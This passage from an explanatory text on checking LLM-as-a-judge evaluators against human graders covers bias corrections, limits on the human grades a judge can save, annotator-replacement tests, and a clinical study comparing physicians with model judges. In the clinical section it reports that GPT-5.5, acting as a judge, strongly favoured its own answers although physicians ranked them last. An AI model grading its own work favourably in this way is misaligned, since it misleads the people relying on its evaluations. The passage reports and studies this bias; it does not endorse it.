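*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this kind of transfer on AI agents. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between two agents were wrong by 4.3 points on average. A Rogan–Gladen correction fitted on one agent and applied to another raised the average error to 6.7 points and did worse than no correction in 58.3% of comparisons. The study attributes this to differences in the judges' error rates between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also finds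 that moderate differences in a judge's error rates can distort the estimates, and that comparisons between models are affected more than single scores.

When the generator changes, people need to grade the new replies. If only the judge changes, the team can keep the recent human grades and run the new judge on the same replies, as long as it did not use those grades to choose the new judge.

### How many human grades a judge can save

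Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human grades needed. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human grades still needs at least 500, however many outputs the judge scores.

The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. No unbiased correction can multiply the value of the human grades by more than

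1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the generator's score.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are bad, and a judge agrees with people on 90% of the 1,000. The judge might catch all 100 bad replies but also fail 100 good ones, so a reply it fails is as likely to be good as bad. Combining the judge's grades with a small sample of human grades would then estimate the share of bad replies about as precisely as 1.8 times as many human grades alone. If the judge instead misses 50 bad replies and fails 50 good ones, the combination is only as precise as 1.25 times as many human grades.

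The result assumes pass-or-fail scores, a random sample of human grades and a correction that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the outputs. A similar limit holds for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict. Comparing the judge's agreement to the generator's score also assumes that grading an answer is about as hard as producing it.

The shop's judge does not meet the condition, because it agrees with people on 87% of replies, while the chatbot is right on only about 73%. The judge makes about half as many mistakes as the chatbot, and at that ratio a more general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to four. The judge's actual factor is only about 1.7.

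In experiments with pass-or-fail verdicts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where grading is much easier than the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. A good tuned judge could therefore save more without contradicting the theorem, but they did not test one.

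High agreement does not guarantee any saving or a correct ranking. The random judge in the earlier kappa example agreed with people on 82% of replies, but its correlation with them is zero, so it would save nothing. At 87% agreement, a judge's pass rate can be up to 13 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it could put two generators in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by nearly 26 points.

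### Could the judge replace one of the graders?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model judge agrees with a group of human graders about as well as one of the graders does. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 outputs.

1. Set Ana's verdicts aside. For each reply, calculate the share of the remaining graders who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with Ana.
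2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as Ana's, and how often Ana's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. If the judge is closer on 15 replies, Ana is closer on 12 and they tie on 73, the judge's figure is 0.88 and Ana's is 0.85.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, that reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than Ana's minus ε.
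4. Repeat this for Ben and Chloe, and adjust the three results for the higher chance of a false positive when running several tests.
5. Calculate the share of graders against whom the judge won. It passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5, which here means winning against two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance, ε, of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With ε at 0.15, the judge clearly beats Ana, but with no allowance, its three-point lead over her could easily be chance. A pass shows that the judge is not worse than most of the graders by more than ε, but not that it is better.

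On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of MT-Bench items and failed, yet it passed on a word-association task where it matched the majority on only 38%. Pairs of human graders agreed 66% of the time on MT-Bench and 33% on the word task, so the same accuracy can be poor on one task and good on another. MT-Bench also had few graders per item, which makes a pass harder to establish.

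When an evaluator passes a check against people, the result applies only to the quality tested. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of what individual parts of a language model do, is an ordinary example of the test in use. Three graduate students each graded 50 items per task. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.89 against the students' 0.81 and beat two of the three, which was enough to pass, although 50 items is the low end of the recommended range.

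The result also depends on who the graders are. A judge can pass because the human graders were careless, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the graders agreed. Disagreement among graders can also make a good judge fail, because it becomes hard to tell whether the judge or a given grader is closer to the rest of the group. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) includes this warning about its own results.

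### Graders who share few outputs

Many projects have each person grade only a few outputs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each. Ten pairs are too few to test the judge reliably against any one person, so the paper reports only how often the judge did at least as well as the person left out.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, extend the test to such data. Each output needs at least three human labels, but they can come from different people, and the test does not use the graders' identities. It repeats the following steps several hundred times:

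1. Draw a random sample of outputs, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels and for the mixed labels.
4. Check whether alpha fell by less than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha.

The judge passes if the fall in alpha stays within this limit in about 95% of the repetitions. For example, if people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the judge may lower alpha by at most 0.04.

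In simulations with 100 outputs, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human graders and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, a set of images with known labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The share rises to 47% when each judge uses its best prompt for each dataset, but some of that increase may come from choosing the prompt on the test itself. Results varied widely by task. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, where adding a judge's label to the people's labels raised alpha from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among people was 0.90, and adding even the best judge's label lowered it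 to 0.61.

The test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2, which is a problem because comparing outputs is one of the most common uses of a judge.

A judge can also pass by matching the majority but not a smaller group that consistently disagrees with it. If the groups are known and each output has enough labels from each group, the researchers suggest testing the judge against each group separately.

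### Medical specialists and prompted judges

Prompted judges need the same checks, even when they are among the strongest models available. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practising US physicians to compare answers to clinical questions in their own specialties. The main set had 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Without knowing which system had written which answer, the physicians compared them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness.

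The researchers then gave the three general models the same pairs, also without names, and compared their rankings with the physicians'. Four systems form six pairs, so five qualities give 30 orderings to match. The last column assumes there were no ties.

| Judge | Average Kendall correlation with physicians | Matching orderings out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
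| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 |

GPT-5.5 had slightly fewer matches than the 15 expected by chance. It strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians ranked them last on all five qualities. The panel did worse than Claude or Gemini alone.

With only four systems, a few reversed pairs can change these correlations considerably. Some pairs were also nearly tied. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini differed by less than one percentage point, so a judge that reversed them was not clearly wrong. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best. A hospital that only wanted to find the best system might have chosen well with any of the judges, but one comparing the other three systems could have been misled.

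OpenEvidence ran the survey and its own tool won, although independent researchers agreed on the method and analysed the data. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the evaluation. These limits weaken the case for the winning tool more than the case for checking judges against people, because GPT-5.5's scores alone would not have shown that physicians disagreed.

### When the human grades are wrong

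Human grades contain errors too, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In the clinical study, weighted kappa between physicians was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. If two people each make independent mistakes on 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts, they agree with each other 82% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them only 90% of the time.

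Random mistakes can also shift a pass rate. If 73% of replies are good and a grader misjudges 10% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones, it will pass 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 68% of all replies. Taking the majority verdict of three such graders raises this to about 72%, if their mistakes are independent. When single verdicts are unreliable, adding graders per reply can therefore help more than adding replies.

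Models and people can disagree without either being wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowdworkers. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. If a shop's graders disagree about a reply, the shop should therefore first check whether its policy covers the case. If several verdicts are still reasonable, it can compare the judge with the spread of human grades, since a single correct label would hide the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this problem.

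The two judges that Tiwari tested did poorly against human raters who agreed almost perfectly with each other, so noise in the human ratings does not explain every gap between judges and people.

A model judge's consistency is not a reason to prefer it to human graders who disagree with each other. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the main judge's scores for the same solution typically varied by about 3.5 points between runs, while blind human graders' marks for a single solution ranged over 24 points. The judges still differed in strictness, which changed how many solutions passed. The human marks, though noisy, made it possible to measure each judge's average difference from them, and subtracting that difference from the judge's scores largely removed these changes.

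Bias that graders share is harder to deal with because adding more of the same graders does not reduce it. In the clinical study, every system did better than its rivals on accuracy and completeness when its answer was longer. Longer answers may have been better, or the physicians may have overrated length. If they overrated it, a judge with the same preference would agree closely with them, and the prediction-powered formula would correct towards their bias. The alternative annotator test would not detect this bias either, since it also treats the group's view as the standard.

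The remedy is a better human standard, such as graders who check each claim against a source. This checking is slow, but it need not cover every output. Dorner and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any cheap but biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. The shop could have ordinary staff grade 1,000 replies and a policy specialist regrade a random 100 of them without seeing the first verdicts. The same formula, with the staff's verdicts in place of the judge's, would then correct the staff's average.
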